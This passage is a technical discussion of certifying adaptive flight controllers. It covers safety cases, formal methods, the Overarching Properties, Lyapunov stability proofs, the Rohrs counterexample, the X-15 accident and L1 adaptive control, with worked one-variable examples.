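The calculation with c and K is a small example of what Wilkinson and colleagues want from model-based design and formal methods. In model-based design, engineers describe a system's behaviour in a mathematical model that they can run, analyse and often turn into code automatically. Formal methods are techniques for proving statements about a model or program. In model checking, one such method, a tool explores every state that the model can reach.

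Proofs and models both help with the problems of testing learned values. A proof can cover a range of gains too large to test, and a model can predict the correct output for a given set of learned values, which gives the tester something to compare with. Wilkinson and colleagues also want discrete-time models for digital controllers, which advance in steps as the computer does. The steps can affect stability. In the simple pitch model, any positive gain would be stable if the controller corrected the error continuously, but a controller that works in these steps becomes unstable above a gain of 2.5.

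Engineers can examine more cases with a simpler model. A chart in Rushby's slides puts flight hardware at the low end of a scale from a hundred cases to ten billion, and abstract state machines at the high end. But simple models leave out details, so engineers still need tests on the real computer. Honeywell's tool chain, described in *Property Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* (2024), uses both methods. It checks properties on a model of the requirements, which stands in for the program, and derives tests from the same requirements to run on the program itself.

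In a 2007 study at the University of York, Alexander and colleagues were less keen on formal methods. They found little established work on adaptive systems and doubted that formal models could match a real system and its environment closely enough. They preferred to rely on the product's design, including safeguards such as monitors.

Wilkinson and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that their proofs hold only as far as the models are accurate. In the pitch example, if c is really 1.25 instead of 0.8, the aircraft becomes unstable at a gain of 1.6, and at 2.0 the error grows by half in every step. The proof moves the uncertainty from the learned gain, which depends on the whole history of the flight, to the effect of the elevator, which engineers know how to measure. That seems an improvement, provided they do measure it.

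### Grouping and covering the learned states

Wilkinson and colleagues lacked a technique for sorting the learned states into equivalence classes (groups within which the system behaves alike) and a technique for measuring how much of the learned state space a team has verified.

In the pitch example, equivalence classes are easy to find. With a gain below 1.25, the error shrinks smoothly towards zero. Above 1.25, it still shrinks but overshoots zero, changing sign at every step. A tester could therefore divide the permitted range into two classes and test a few gains in each, along with the boundary.

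The appendix to their study mentions that classes can also be formed from continuity. If a small change in the gain can cause only a small change in behaviour, a test at one gain also provides evidence about nearby gains. In the model, the factor 1 − 0.8K changes by 0.8 when K changes by 1. A test at K = 1.25 gives a factor of zero, so the factor cannot exceed 0.6 in size for any gain from 0.5 to 2.0, and one test covers that whole range. This works only because the engineers already knew from the model how fast the factor could change.

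The approach becomes harder with more parameters. With ten gains, the team needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests if each test covers half of each gain's range, and 10¹⁰, or ten billion, if each covers a tenth. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that finding the classes takes detailed knowledge of the application and its computer.

Measuring coverage by the share of the learned state space, by volume, that a team has covered with tests or proofs could mislead badly. In the earlier example with ten learned parameters, a team could report 99.9999 percent coverage and still have missed all of the small dangerous region. A useful measure would probably have to count classes of behaviour or account for which states the controller is likely to reach. If developers can prove a property for every permitted value, as in the pitch example, they don't need a coverage measure for that property.

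Verification coverage is a difficulty for neural networks in general. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* collects case studies of new approaches to assurance. In one, the analysis of a detection system that uses a neural network exposed coverage problems that other approaches had left implicit. In another, Späth and colleagues (2025) combined formal verification with in-flight safety nets for a network that imitates a validated table of collision-avoidance rules. This combination does not depend on a single coverage figure and may also suit learned gains, but a controller that learns in flight has no fixed target like the table.

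### Building the safety case

In Rushby's account, all assurance consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Standards such as DO-178B usually specify only the evidence and leave the claims and arguments implicit, so it can be hard to tell what a piece of evidence is for. For example, Rushby asks whether code coverage is supposed to show that the tests are good or that the requirements are. In a safety case, the developer has to write down all three parts, and independent assessors evaluate them. British authorities already used this approach for air traffic management and defence when he wrote.

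A small part of the safety case for the example controller might look like this:

Claim: Learning cannot make the aircraft unstable in pitch.

Argument: The aircraft is stable with every gain from 0.5 to 2.0, and the controller never uses a gain outside that range.

Evidence: The stability calculation, the proof about the range check, and flight measurements which show that c does not exceed 0.8.

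Rushby writes the general form as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

which means that the claim C follows logically from the description of the system S together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. The value of c is one of the assumptions here. The developers have to support each assumption with an analysis of its own, because the logic guarantees nothing if one of them is false.

Alexander and colleagues outlined possible higher levels of such an argument. They divide flight into normal behaviour, abnormal but safe behaviour, and unsafe behaviour, and assume that the main value of an adaptive controller is to make the unsafe region smaller. A developer could then claim that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one by showing that it behaves practically the same wherever the conventional system is safe, and is also safe in some situations where the conventional system is not. The developer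 would compare the two controllers side by side in the safe regions and simulate damage in the rest.

The developer could instead claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a common test in British safety law. The developer would then argue that only adaptation can provide the benefit, that the remaining risk is tolerable, and that reducing it further would cost more than it was worth. Comparing the example controller with a conventional system looks easier, since a conventional controller for the same aircraft should exist and the developer can measure its behaviour.

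Alexander and colleagues thought that arguments about the product should come first, supported by arguments about the development process. They would normally have based their patterns on successful safety cases, but none existed for adaptive flight control, so they worked from first principles. They thought it "highly improbable" that all of the patterns would last.

Developers often want several independent lines of evidence, such as a proof and a set of tests. However, Rushby cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that, under some prior beliefs, more tests without a failure can reduce confidence in the method used to judge the tests instead of raising confidence in the system. This does not happen if one line of evidence supports an absolute claim, as a proof does.

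The argument can also be wrong, and Rushby thinks its soundness may be the weakest part of a safety case. He tested a method for checking arguments on a design taken from a real incident. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel. One of the two computers managing the fuel could not send its output, but the selection logic rated it the healthier and put it in control. Each computer contained a pair of processors that checked each other. Rushby described such a pair very abstractly and had an automatic solver look for ways it could fail. The solver confirmed the safety claim only after he added three assumptions. One was that two faulty processors never produce the same wrong output, which engineers could easily take for granted and never write down.

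### The problem of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one problem she identifies is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. An engineer who sets out to show that a system is safe may not look very hard for ways it is dangerous.

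This could happen in the pitch example, where the safety case depends on c staying at or below 0.8. A team trying to confirm that limit could fly a thousand flights with a normal load and find the expected value every time. A team trying to refute it would ask what could make the elevator more effective, and might fly once with a load far to the rear of the aircraft. That one flight would test the claim better than the thousand normal flights, although they would look like far more evidence.

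The standard example of a safety case failing in practice is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. In his 2009 accident report, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" because it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the accident to illustrate a paperwork culture, in which people write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. One bad safety case does not discredit the method, but it shows that people can mistake a long document for a careful one.

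It is unclear how common confirmation bias is in safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this a credible criticism of safety cases, though they reject some others, such as the idea that developers only ever write them at the end of a project.

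Some defenders of safety cases reply that the same people would be just as biased under any other system. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae recalled Leveson's suggestion that safety cases lead regulators to think like the developer when they should act as opponents. Peter Ladkin asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf were not badly biased in the same way. In another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor knew of companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias.

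These are personal impressions, and people who work in two systems can fail to notice a bias the systems share. The comparison is fair, though. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work either, despite aviation's good safety record. A developer who followed DO-178C because it was the standard, without asking whether the requirements were right, would make much the same mistake.

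A more constructive reply is Assurance 2.0, a method that requires developers to look for defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence might be wrong. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how they do this by writing counterclaims and even whole counter-cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this method, a case is incomplete until the developers have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. In the pitch example, "a rearward load may raise c above 0.8" would be a defeater, and the team would have to investigate it or openly accept the doubt before finishing its case.

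This only works if someone thinks of the defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters can also suffer from confirmation bias. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that reviewers record why they included or dismissed each defeater, so that others can check their reasoning. Quantifying confidence in a case does not solve the problem, because people can manipulate the numbers, and *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any technique for calculating them gives trustworthy results.

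The criticism applies more to some parts of the case than to others. A proof about the range check is hard to bias because a machine can check it, but the choice of assumptions is much easier to bias. For a controller that learns, the assumptions about the aircraft matter most, so an independent team should spend its time on those.

### The Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA have also worked on a more general way to approve new technology. The work began with a workshop in 2015 that the FAA sponsored, and it produced three statements called the Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them:

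- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders, including regulators, need.
- Correctness: the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact on safety.

Suppose the gain is safe only up to 1.6 but the requirements allow 2.0. The controller then lacks Intent, even if its code is perfect. If the range check lets the "not a number" value through, the controller lacks Correctness. If the developers leave in an unrequested maintenance function for loading new gains, and someone could trigger it in flight, the controller lacks Innocuity.

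Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, the Overarching Properties, are properties that any product deserving approval should have, whereas a system safety property in Wilkinson and colleagues' sense, such as stability, belongs to a particular controller. Daw and Holloway call it a misconception to equate the Overarching Properties with qualities such as robustness. Developers should include such a quality in the product's description, demonstrate it as part of Correctness, and consider under Innocuity what happens when the product meets conditions outside those they tested. The five safety objectives fit easily into this scheme as statements of what the description of an adaptive flight controller should contain.

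The Overarching Properties also leave out part of what an adaptive system needs. They assume that the stakeholders know enough to say what they want, and they do not cover how to perform the safety assessment. Wilkinson and colleagues start with those two tasks because the requirements for an adaptive system are so hard to get right. No one has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient for approval. Holloway states that their sufficiency is an assumption and that his document is not official guidance.

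The group that developed the properties first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product had them. Case studies in 2018 found weaknesses in that approach, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) describes how to build and assess these arguments. A developer using the properties therefore writes something very like a safety case.

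*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the properties too abstract to be a complete means of compliance unless someone refines them, and *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) adds that the lack of a clear checklist makes them harder to enforce. Daw and Holloway reply that the properties are deliberately general and that real and realistic projects already use them successfully, and they list 14 case studies.

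In one case study, on a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery, the researchers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because they could not show that their data were representative enough. The properties helped them find this gap but not close it. Daw and Holloway present the case studies as explorations of possible means of compliance, not as approvals.

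### Is a major change in regulation unnecessary?

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that their approach fits the current regulatory framework and that "no major change need be contemplated". This is probably right legally, since developers may already propose their own means of compliance.

Yet Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend new policy instruments to bring DO-178C and a revised ARP4761, the safety assessment standard, into use. They asked for the revision to include a method for building safety cases, because they found the old edition's guidance on this limited and incomplete. The FAA has since recognised DO-178C, and SAE revised ARP4761 in 2023. These changes to the rules are modest and don't contradict the conclusion.

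The other admissions are harder to reconcile with it. Wilkinson and colleagues know of no rule for deciding when the requirements are complete. Developers of conventional systems have no such rule either, and regulators still approve their products. But a missing requirement is less risky in a conventional controller, because the controller does not find new gains during a flight. The lack of a rule does not necessarily mean the regulations must change, but it does make the regulators' judgement more difficult.

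The missing tools matter more in practice, because a regulator can accept an alternative means of compliance only if the developer has one to offer. Wilkinson and colleagues report gaps in showing that the compiled program on the flight computer meets its requirements and always finishes its calculations in time. They also lack the two techniques for learned states, and note that few developers have experience with formal methods.

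Wilkinson and colleagues did not determine whether the methods and constraints they propose are enough to meet every objective of DO-178C, so "no major change" is a prediction for the objectives that remain unresolved. An earlier report by the Honeywell team, *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013), calls the research preliminary.

Later work supports the prediction only for easier systems. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) anticipates no change to European regulation, but it assumes that all learning takes place offline. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) shows that developers can meet every objective of the current standards for a machine-learning system if they make certain assumptions about the development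 process and if a failure would have only minor consequences. The example controller, by contrast, learns in flight, and its failure could cause the crew to lose control of the aircraft.

Daw and Holloway call it a fundamental shift in certification philosophy to go from meeting agreed objectives to arguing that a new system is safe. Developers then have to propose and justify the objectives as well as the activities, and regulators have to judge whether the reasoning is sound. Wilkinson and colleagues make a safety case their first step, so they are asking for at least part of this shift even if the text of the regulations stays the same. They recommend trying the whole method on an actual adaptive controller, including in a flight test. This could show which unresolved objectives need a new rule rather than just a better tool.

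## Stability and convergence

The first of the five safety objectives is to ensure before flight that the adaptive algorithm is stable and converges. Wilkinson and colleagues apply this objective to both the learning algorithm and the closed loop it forms with the aircraft. Developers must state the assumptions behind their proofs, such as linear aircraft dynamics, and set constraints, such as a maximum convergence time. They must also choose a learning rate that balances stability against speed of convergence.

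The wording of the objective covers three different properties and leaves out a fourth, robustness.

- Stability: the system stays near its intended state, or returns to it, after a disturbance.
- Convergence of the tracking error: the difference between the aircraft's response and the reference model's shrinks to zero.
- Convergence of the learned parameters: the learned values settle. Engineers hope they settle at the true values, but they may not.
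- Robustness: the controller keeps its stability and performance when the aircraft differs from the engineers' model or meets disturbances that they did not model.

A controller can be stable and converge in both senses without being robust. A controller with a single unknown is enough to show this.

### A controller with one unknown

Let x be an aircraft's pitch rate in degrees per second and u the control signal. A prime marks a rate of change, and the aircraft obeys

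x′ = θx + u

The number θ describes how the aircraft behaves when left alone. If it is negative, a disturbance dies away, and if it is positive, the disturbance grows. The engineers do not know θ. They want the aircraft to follow a reference model that moves smoothly towards the pilot's command r:

xm′ = −2xm + 2r

If they knew θ, they could cancel its effect exactly. Instead, the controller uses an estimate, θ̂:

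u = −θ̂x − 2x + 2r

It updates the estimate from the tracking error e = x − xm, with a positive learning rate γ:

θ̂′ = γex

If the aircraft is pitching up faster than the reference model, both e and x are positive, so the estimate rises and the controller pushes back harder. Substituting u into the aircraft's equation and subtracting the reference model gives

e′ = (θ − θ̂)x − 2e

The usual way to prove stability is Lyapunov's method. The engineer looks for a quantity V that behaves like energy, in that it is positive everywhere except at the desired state and never increases. A suitable choice here is

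V = e²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

For a constant θ, its rate of change is

V′ = ee′ − (θ − θ̂)θ̂′/γ

V′ = (θ − θ̂)ex − 2e² − (θ − θ̂)ex

V′ = −2e²

The engineers chose this learning rule because it makes the terms with the unknown θ cancel. V can never increase, so the tracking error and the estimate stay bounded for any value of θ.

The tracking error e also converges to zero if the command stays bounded. V decreases at a rate of 2e² and cannot fall below zero, so the integral of e² over all time is finite. The bounded command limits how fast e can change, so e cannot keep returning in ever-shorter spikes while the integral stays finite.

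### Learning the wrong value

The proof does not show that θ̂ reaches θ. Suppose that θ is 2, the estimate starts at 0, γ is 1 and the pilot commands no pitching, so r = 0. A gust then gives the aircraft a pitch rate of 1. The reference model stays at zero, so e equals x and the equations reduce to

x′ = −θ̂x

θ̂′ = x²

Their solution is x = 1/cosh t and θ̂ = tanh t. The pitch rate decays to zero, as it should, but the estimate settles at 1, half the true value, because the controller stops adapting as the pitching motion dies out.

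The mistake becomes visible with the next command. If the pilot asks for 1 degree per second and the estimate stays at 1, the aircraft heads for 2 degrees per second. The tracking error restarts the learning, which eventually corrects the estimate, but the aircraft overshoots first.

To learn the true value of θ, the controller needs persistent excitation, meaning that the signals it learns from must never fade out. For this controller, the total of x² over any period of a certain fixed length must exceed a fixed positive amount, however late the period starts. In the gust example, the total over all time is only 1, so later periods contribute almost nothing. A steady command of 1 would provide enough excitation. The pitch rate would then tend to 1, and the tracking error could stay at zero only if θ̂ equalled θ.

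Controllers with more parameters need more varied signals to learn from. Jacklin explains that a controller often finds a good control signal before it has finished learning, and the small remaining error then provides little information for further learning. Engineers can add an excitation signal, but this worsens steady performance. They can also pause learning when the error is small.

### What the proof leaves out

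The proof does not limit how long convergence takes. Suppose θ is 3, γ is 1, the estimate again starts at 0 and there is no command. A disturbance of 0.001 degrees per second grows at first because the estimate is too low to stabilize the aircraft. The pitch rate peaks at about 1 degree per second after 7.6 seconds, then dies away. If the disturbance is a thousand times smaller, the pitch rate reaches the same peak after 14.5 seconds. V falls throughout in both cases. Jacklin considers the lack of a time limit important because an adaptive controller that learns too slowly may be useless for its task.

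The proof also assumes that θ is constant. If θ changes, the calculation gives

V′ = −2e² + (θ − θ̂)θ′/γ

and V may increase. Jacklin writes that if damage changes the aircraft's equations, a Lyapunov proof gives no information about stability. This is too strong for a single sudden change in θ, because V jumps to a new value and then starts to fall again. It is right about damage that changes something the controller does not estimate. The equation here assumes that the control signal has its full effect, for example, and a broken elevator would violate that assumption.

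A more serious gap is that the proof cannot show how close the system is to instability, because V′ = −2e² holds for every positive learning rate. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) identifies this missing stability margin as a basic limit of standard Lyapunov theory.

The missing margin is easy to calculate for the one-variable controller. Suppose that θ is 0, the pilot holds a steady command r, and the control signal reaches the elevator late. For small deviations from the steady state, the controller acts like a linear one, and the loop becomes unstable at a delay of

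arctan(2ω/(γr²))/ω seconds, where ω² = 2 + √(4 + γ²r⁴)

With a command of 1 degree per second, this gives the following limits:

| Learning rate γ | Delay at which the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 785 milliseconds |
| 1 | 647 milliseconds |
| 10 | 175 milliseconds |
| 100 | 20 milliseconds |

At a learning rate of 100, the controller is stable in the model, its tracking error goes to zero, and its estimate reaches the true value. But a delay of 20 milliseconds, one cycle of a computer running at 50 Hz, makes it unstable.

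Stability depends on the command r as well as the learning rate γ, because the two appear only in the combination γr². At a learning rate of 1, a command of 10 degrees per second also reduces the tolerable delay to 20 milliseconds. In a fixed linear controller, the size of the pilot's command has no effect on stability.

### The Rohrs counterexample

A delay is a simple case of unmodelled dynamics, which are motions or lags of the real system that the model leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed how harmful these can be in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The stability proofs of the time assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of successive lags between the control signal and the output. Rohrs and colleagues thought this assumption unrealistic, because every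 physical system has fast dynamics that nobody models accurately.

They simulated an adaptive controller with the plant

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where s is the standard variable for describing how a system responds at different frequencies. The controller's design took only the first factor into account. The second describes a fast motion that dies away about 15 times more quickly, which an engineer might reasonably ignore. The reference model was 3/(s + 3), and the controller started from gains that were stable for the full plant.

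| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | Stable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Gains drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Gains drift, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles per second, the plant's response lags the control signal by half a cycle. Each correction therefore pushes the wrong way, and the learning rule makes it stronger. The runs with a slower or constant disturbance fail because the controller cannot remove the disturbance. Some error always remains, and the learning rule keeps changing the gains in response to it.

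The fixed-gain version of this loop was far from instability. A calculation with the full plant shows that the feedback gain could rise from its starting value of 0.65 to about 17 before the loop became unstable, but the learning raised the gain until none of that margin remained.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Their runs with disturbances are harder to dismiss than their runs with commands, since no designer can choose the disturbances. The command was large and at exactly the worst frequency, and they acknowledge choosing its size so that the failure would appear in a reasonable simulation time. They also found that a smaller disturbance only postpones the instability, and that halving the amount that remains in the output makes the failure take four times as long.

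The journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström and an editor's note that the work had spurred discussion among adaptive control researchers for years. Researchers have since changed the learning rules. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection, which stops the learned parameters at fixed bounds, and prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants that do not change with time and whose states are all measurable. Certifiers should therefore give little credit to a proof that ignores unmodelled dynamics, but the counterexample does not rule out every adaptive controller.

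### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew in the 1960s. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, built by Minneapolis Honeywell. On 15 November 1967 that aircraft went out of control and broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014), it was the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

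The MH-96 used a simpler method than the one-variable controller. It monitored the control signal for oscillations at around half a cycle per second, where its designers expected instability. It lowered its gain when the oscillations grew too large and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain about as high as stability allowed. This worked well on most flights. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains. But the design always left only a small stability margin.

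Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the accident from an account based on radio communications. An electrical disturbance slightly degraded control during the climb, and the aircraft's heading began to drift. Near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees to the right of its path. It then turned sideways and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive, but the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke apart.

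Dydek and colleagues then simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived and spun, and its controller went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce Adams's excessive wing rocking or his recovery from the spin. They also designed a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof, and the simulated aircraft completed the same flight with it. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with this controller.

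That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The simulation shows that a large loss of control effectiveness could have caused a similar crash, not that it did. The new controller also had an advantage, because its designers knew which failure it would face and built it to handle a loss of effectiveness.

Later work attributes less of the accident to the controller. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found that failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments had strongly affected the pilot's decisions. They also blame oversights in the design of the pilot's displays and controls. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the initial electrical fault to an experiment aboard the aircraft. By contrast, Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* repeats a NASA report's older verdict that the aircraft crashed because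 its adaptive controller was stable but not robust.

The newer account seems more convincing, since the heading drift and the spin came before the limit cycle. The limit cycle still mattered because it removed any remaining chance of recovery. Despite the accident, NASA's Space Launch System rocket has an adaptive controller that borrows concepts from the X-15's MH-96.

### What could replace gain and phase margins

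A fixed controller can have a guaranteed stability margin. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) gives the margins for the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that uses a model of the aircraft. The loop stays stable if the strength of any one control signal falls by up to half or grows by any amount, or if the signal lags by up to 60 degrees. These margins hold at every flight condition for which engineers design the regulator.

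For an adaptive controller, whose gains change, a possible replacement is the time-delay margin, the extra delay that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The table for the one-variable controller lists this margin. Engineers can estimate it for any controller by increasing the delay in a simulation until control fails. Nguyen's slides, like the table, show the margin shrinking as the learning rate rises. However, an adaptive controller's margin also depends on the command, so a test at one command does not establish the margin at another.

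Nguyen also lists four metrics that NASA researchers proposed in 2009: stability margin, transient performance, steady-state error and control limiting. The one-variable controller can illustrate what each could measure. In this example, the learning rate is 1, the command is 1 degree per second, and θ suddenly rises by 1 after the learning has settled.

- Stability margin: if θ was 0 before the change and is 1 after it, the loop then tolerates a delay of about 390 milliseconds.
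- Transient performance: the tracking error peaks at about 0.46 degrees per second and falls below 0.05 within three seconds. If θ instead falls by 1, the peak is only about 0.29, but the error takes almost seven seconds to fall below 0.05.
- Steady-state error: the error tends to zero in the model. A real aircraft would have some left over because of noise and disturbances.
- Control limiting: the model lets the control signal grow as large as it likes, whereas a real elevator has a stop. Engineers would need to know how often the controller reaches the stop and what it learns there.

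Control limiting can cause an adaptive controller to learn incorrectly, because the error produced when the elevator reaches its stop looks like a change in the aircraft. The controller that Dydek and colleagues designed for the X-15 calculates how much of the error comes from the stop and learns only from the rest.

Some of these metrics also fit the existing regulations. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the US rules for large airliners require results, such as a return to nearly the original speed after a disturbance, and do not mention gain or phase margins. A limit on how long the tracking error lasts takes a similar form, and engineers can check it in simulation and in flight.

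In 2018 Nguyen thought the metrics still needed validation in simulations and flight tests. He wanted metrics rigorous enough for theorists but simple enough for practising engineers, and he saw the lack of practical tools for stability analysis as perhaps one of the biggest barriers to adaptive control. Jacklin worried in 2008 that the officials who approve a controller may give even correct Lyapunov proofs little credit, because few engineers find them easy to understand.

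### L1 adaptive control

In the one-variable controller, a higher learning rate shrinks the tracking error but reduces the tolerable delay. L1 adaptive control is meant to avoid this trade-off, and Wilkinson and colleagues name it as an example of a design with proven stability and convergence. It adds a predictor, a model of the aircraft that runs inside the controller. The learning rule compares the predictor with the real aircraft and adjusts its estimate very quickly. A low-pass filter then lets only the slower part of the correction through to the elevator, so the estimate can swing rapidly without shaking the aircraft.

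The one-variable aircraft shows how this works. The controller now uses

u = −2x + v

where v is the filtered version of 2r − θ̂x. A filter with bandwidth b makes v follow its input at a rate

v′ = b(2r − θ̂x − v)

If the learning is extremely fast, θ̂x matches the true effect θx, which equals x′ − u. Substituting this, and using v = u + 2x, gives

v′ = 2b(r − x) − bx′

Integrating from a start at rest leads to

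u = −(2 + b)x + 2b∫(r − x)dt

The tolerable delay now depends on the filter rather than the learning rate. When θ is 0, it is about 324 milliseconds for b = 2 and 67 milliseconds for b = 20. A wider filter corrects disturbances better but reduces the tolerable delay. The designer still has to make this trade-off, but does so by choosing a fixed filter and can calculate the result in advance.

The formula is also that of an ordinary proportional-integral (PI) controller, which combines the present measurement with the accumulated past error and does not learn. The main argument of *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) is that the L1 controller is essentially a PI controller. PI controllers are known to be robust, to reject constant disturbances and to follow constant commands, so on this view adaptation is not needed to explain the good results that researchers have reported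 for L1 control.

Another critique from 2014 argued that the filter reduces robustness to unmodelled dynamics and that very fast learning makes the equations hard to solve numerically. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), which applies L1 control to electrical networks, replies that the critique put the filter in the wrong place, at the input to the reference model, and that engineers can design the filter without knowing the unmodelled dynamics. It accepts that the numerical difficulty exists but argues that engineers can remedy it. It adds that L1 control limits the error while the system is still adapting, which standard model-reference controllers cannot guarantee.

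These replies defend the filter, but they do not show that a PI controller would do worse. If an L1 controller behaves almost exactly like a fixed linear one, engineers can calculate its margins by conventional methods, which is what a certifier wants. But the developer could then build the PI controller instead and avoid certifying learning software. To justify the learning, the developer should show a realistic failure that the L1 controller handles and the PI controller does not.

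The flight-test evidence here does not provide this comparison. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the US Air Force Test Pilot School validated a "much more robust" adaptive controller from the University of Illinois, designed to work on any aircraft with electronic flight controls. The report is a photograph caption that does not name the method or give any measurements.

### Recent work on margins

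Work published in 2026 has produced stability margins for some nonlinear and data-driven controllers. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) studies filters that change a controller's command when it would take the system out of a safe region. When such a filter is active and has a single safety limit of a certain form, it is equivalent to a simple loop with exact gain, phase and delay margins. The filter does not learn, so the result does not apply directly to adaptive controllers, but it suggests that engineers can sometimes find a part of a nonlinear controller to which the classical margins still apply.

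*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) proposes a method that includes learning from data in operation. In the paper, a "robustness margin" is the error between the model and the real system that a controller must allow for. The controller starts with several candidate margins and tests each against incoming data. For each candidate, it accumulates evidence against the hypothesis that the real error exceeds that candidate with a probability of α or more, and it uses the smallest candidate that passes. The engineer chooses α and δ, where δ limits the chance of certifying a candidate that is too small. This guarantee holds no matter when the test stops.

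The method gives a certifier an explicit probability of being wrong, but in aviation that probability would have to be very small. With α at 1 percent and δ at 0.1 percent, a candidate needs at least 688 independent observations without an excessive error. Jacklin notes that certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion. Setting α to one in a billion would require almost seven billion observations, or more than two years of data at 100 a second. Flight data could refine a margin that engineers had already established by other means, but could hardly establish one on its own.

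Control over convergence time has also improved, but not enough for certification. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026) reviews controllers that let designers choose in advance when the error must reach its target. It gives high priority to the lack of a single certificate that covers reaching the target, staying there and remaining robust afterwards. A certifier would want all three, since an aircraft has to keep flying after its controller has converged.

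### A requirement that a certifier could verify

Safety objective 1 becomes useful to a certifier when developers turn it into numbers. For the one-variable controller, they could write:

"While the command is steady at 1 degree per second and θ changes suddenly by no more than 1, the tracking error shall not exceed 0.5 degrees per second. It shall fall below 0.05 within 8 seconds and stay there. At the same command, the loop shall remain stable with up to 200 milliseconds of added delay in the control signal."

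The requirement holds under these assumptions:

- θ lies between −1 and 1 before and after the change, and does not change again during the 8 seconds.
- The estimate had settled at the true value before the change.
- The control signal has its full modelled effect and does not reach the elevator's stop.
- Gusts and sensor noise are small enough to ignore.
- The computer runs fast enough for the continuous equations to describe it.

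The certifier can check the error limits by simulation and the delay tolerance by calculation. The Lyapunov proof applies to learning rates of 0.01, 1 and 100, but only a rate of 1 passes these checks. With that rate, the largest error is about 0.46, the slowest recovery takes almost seven seconds, and the loop tolerates at least 390 milliseconds of delay. A rate of 100 fails because the loop becomes unstable at a delay of about 20 milliseconds. A rate of 0.01 fails because the error exceeds 0.5 within a second when θ rises by 1.

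A requirement for a real aircraft would cover several linked motions and a range of commands. Objective 1 also calls for developers to design monitors that detect when an assumption is violated during operation and to specify how the system recovers.

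## Limits on when and what the system may learn

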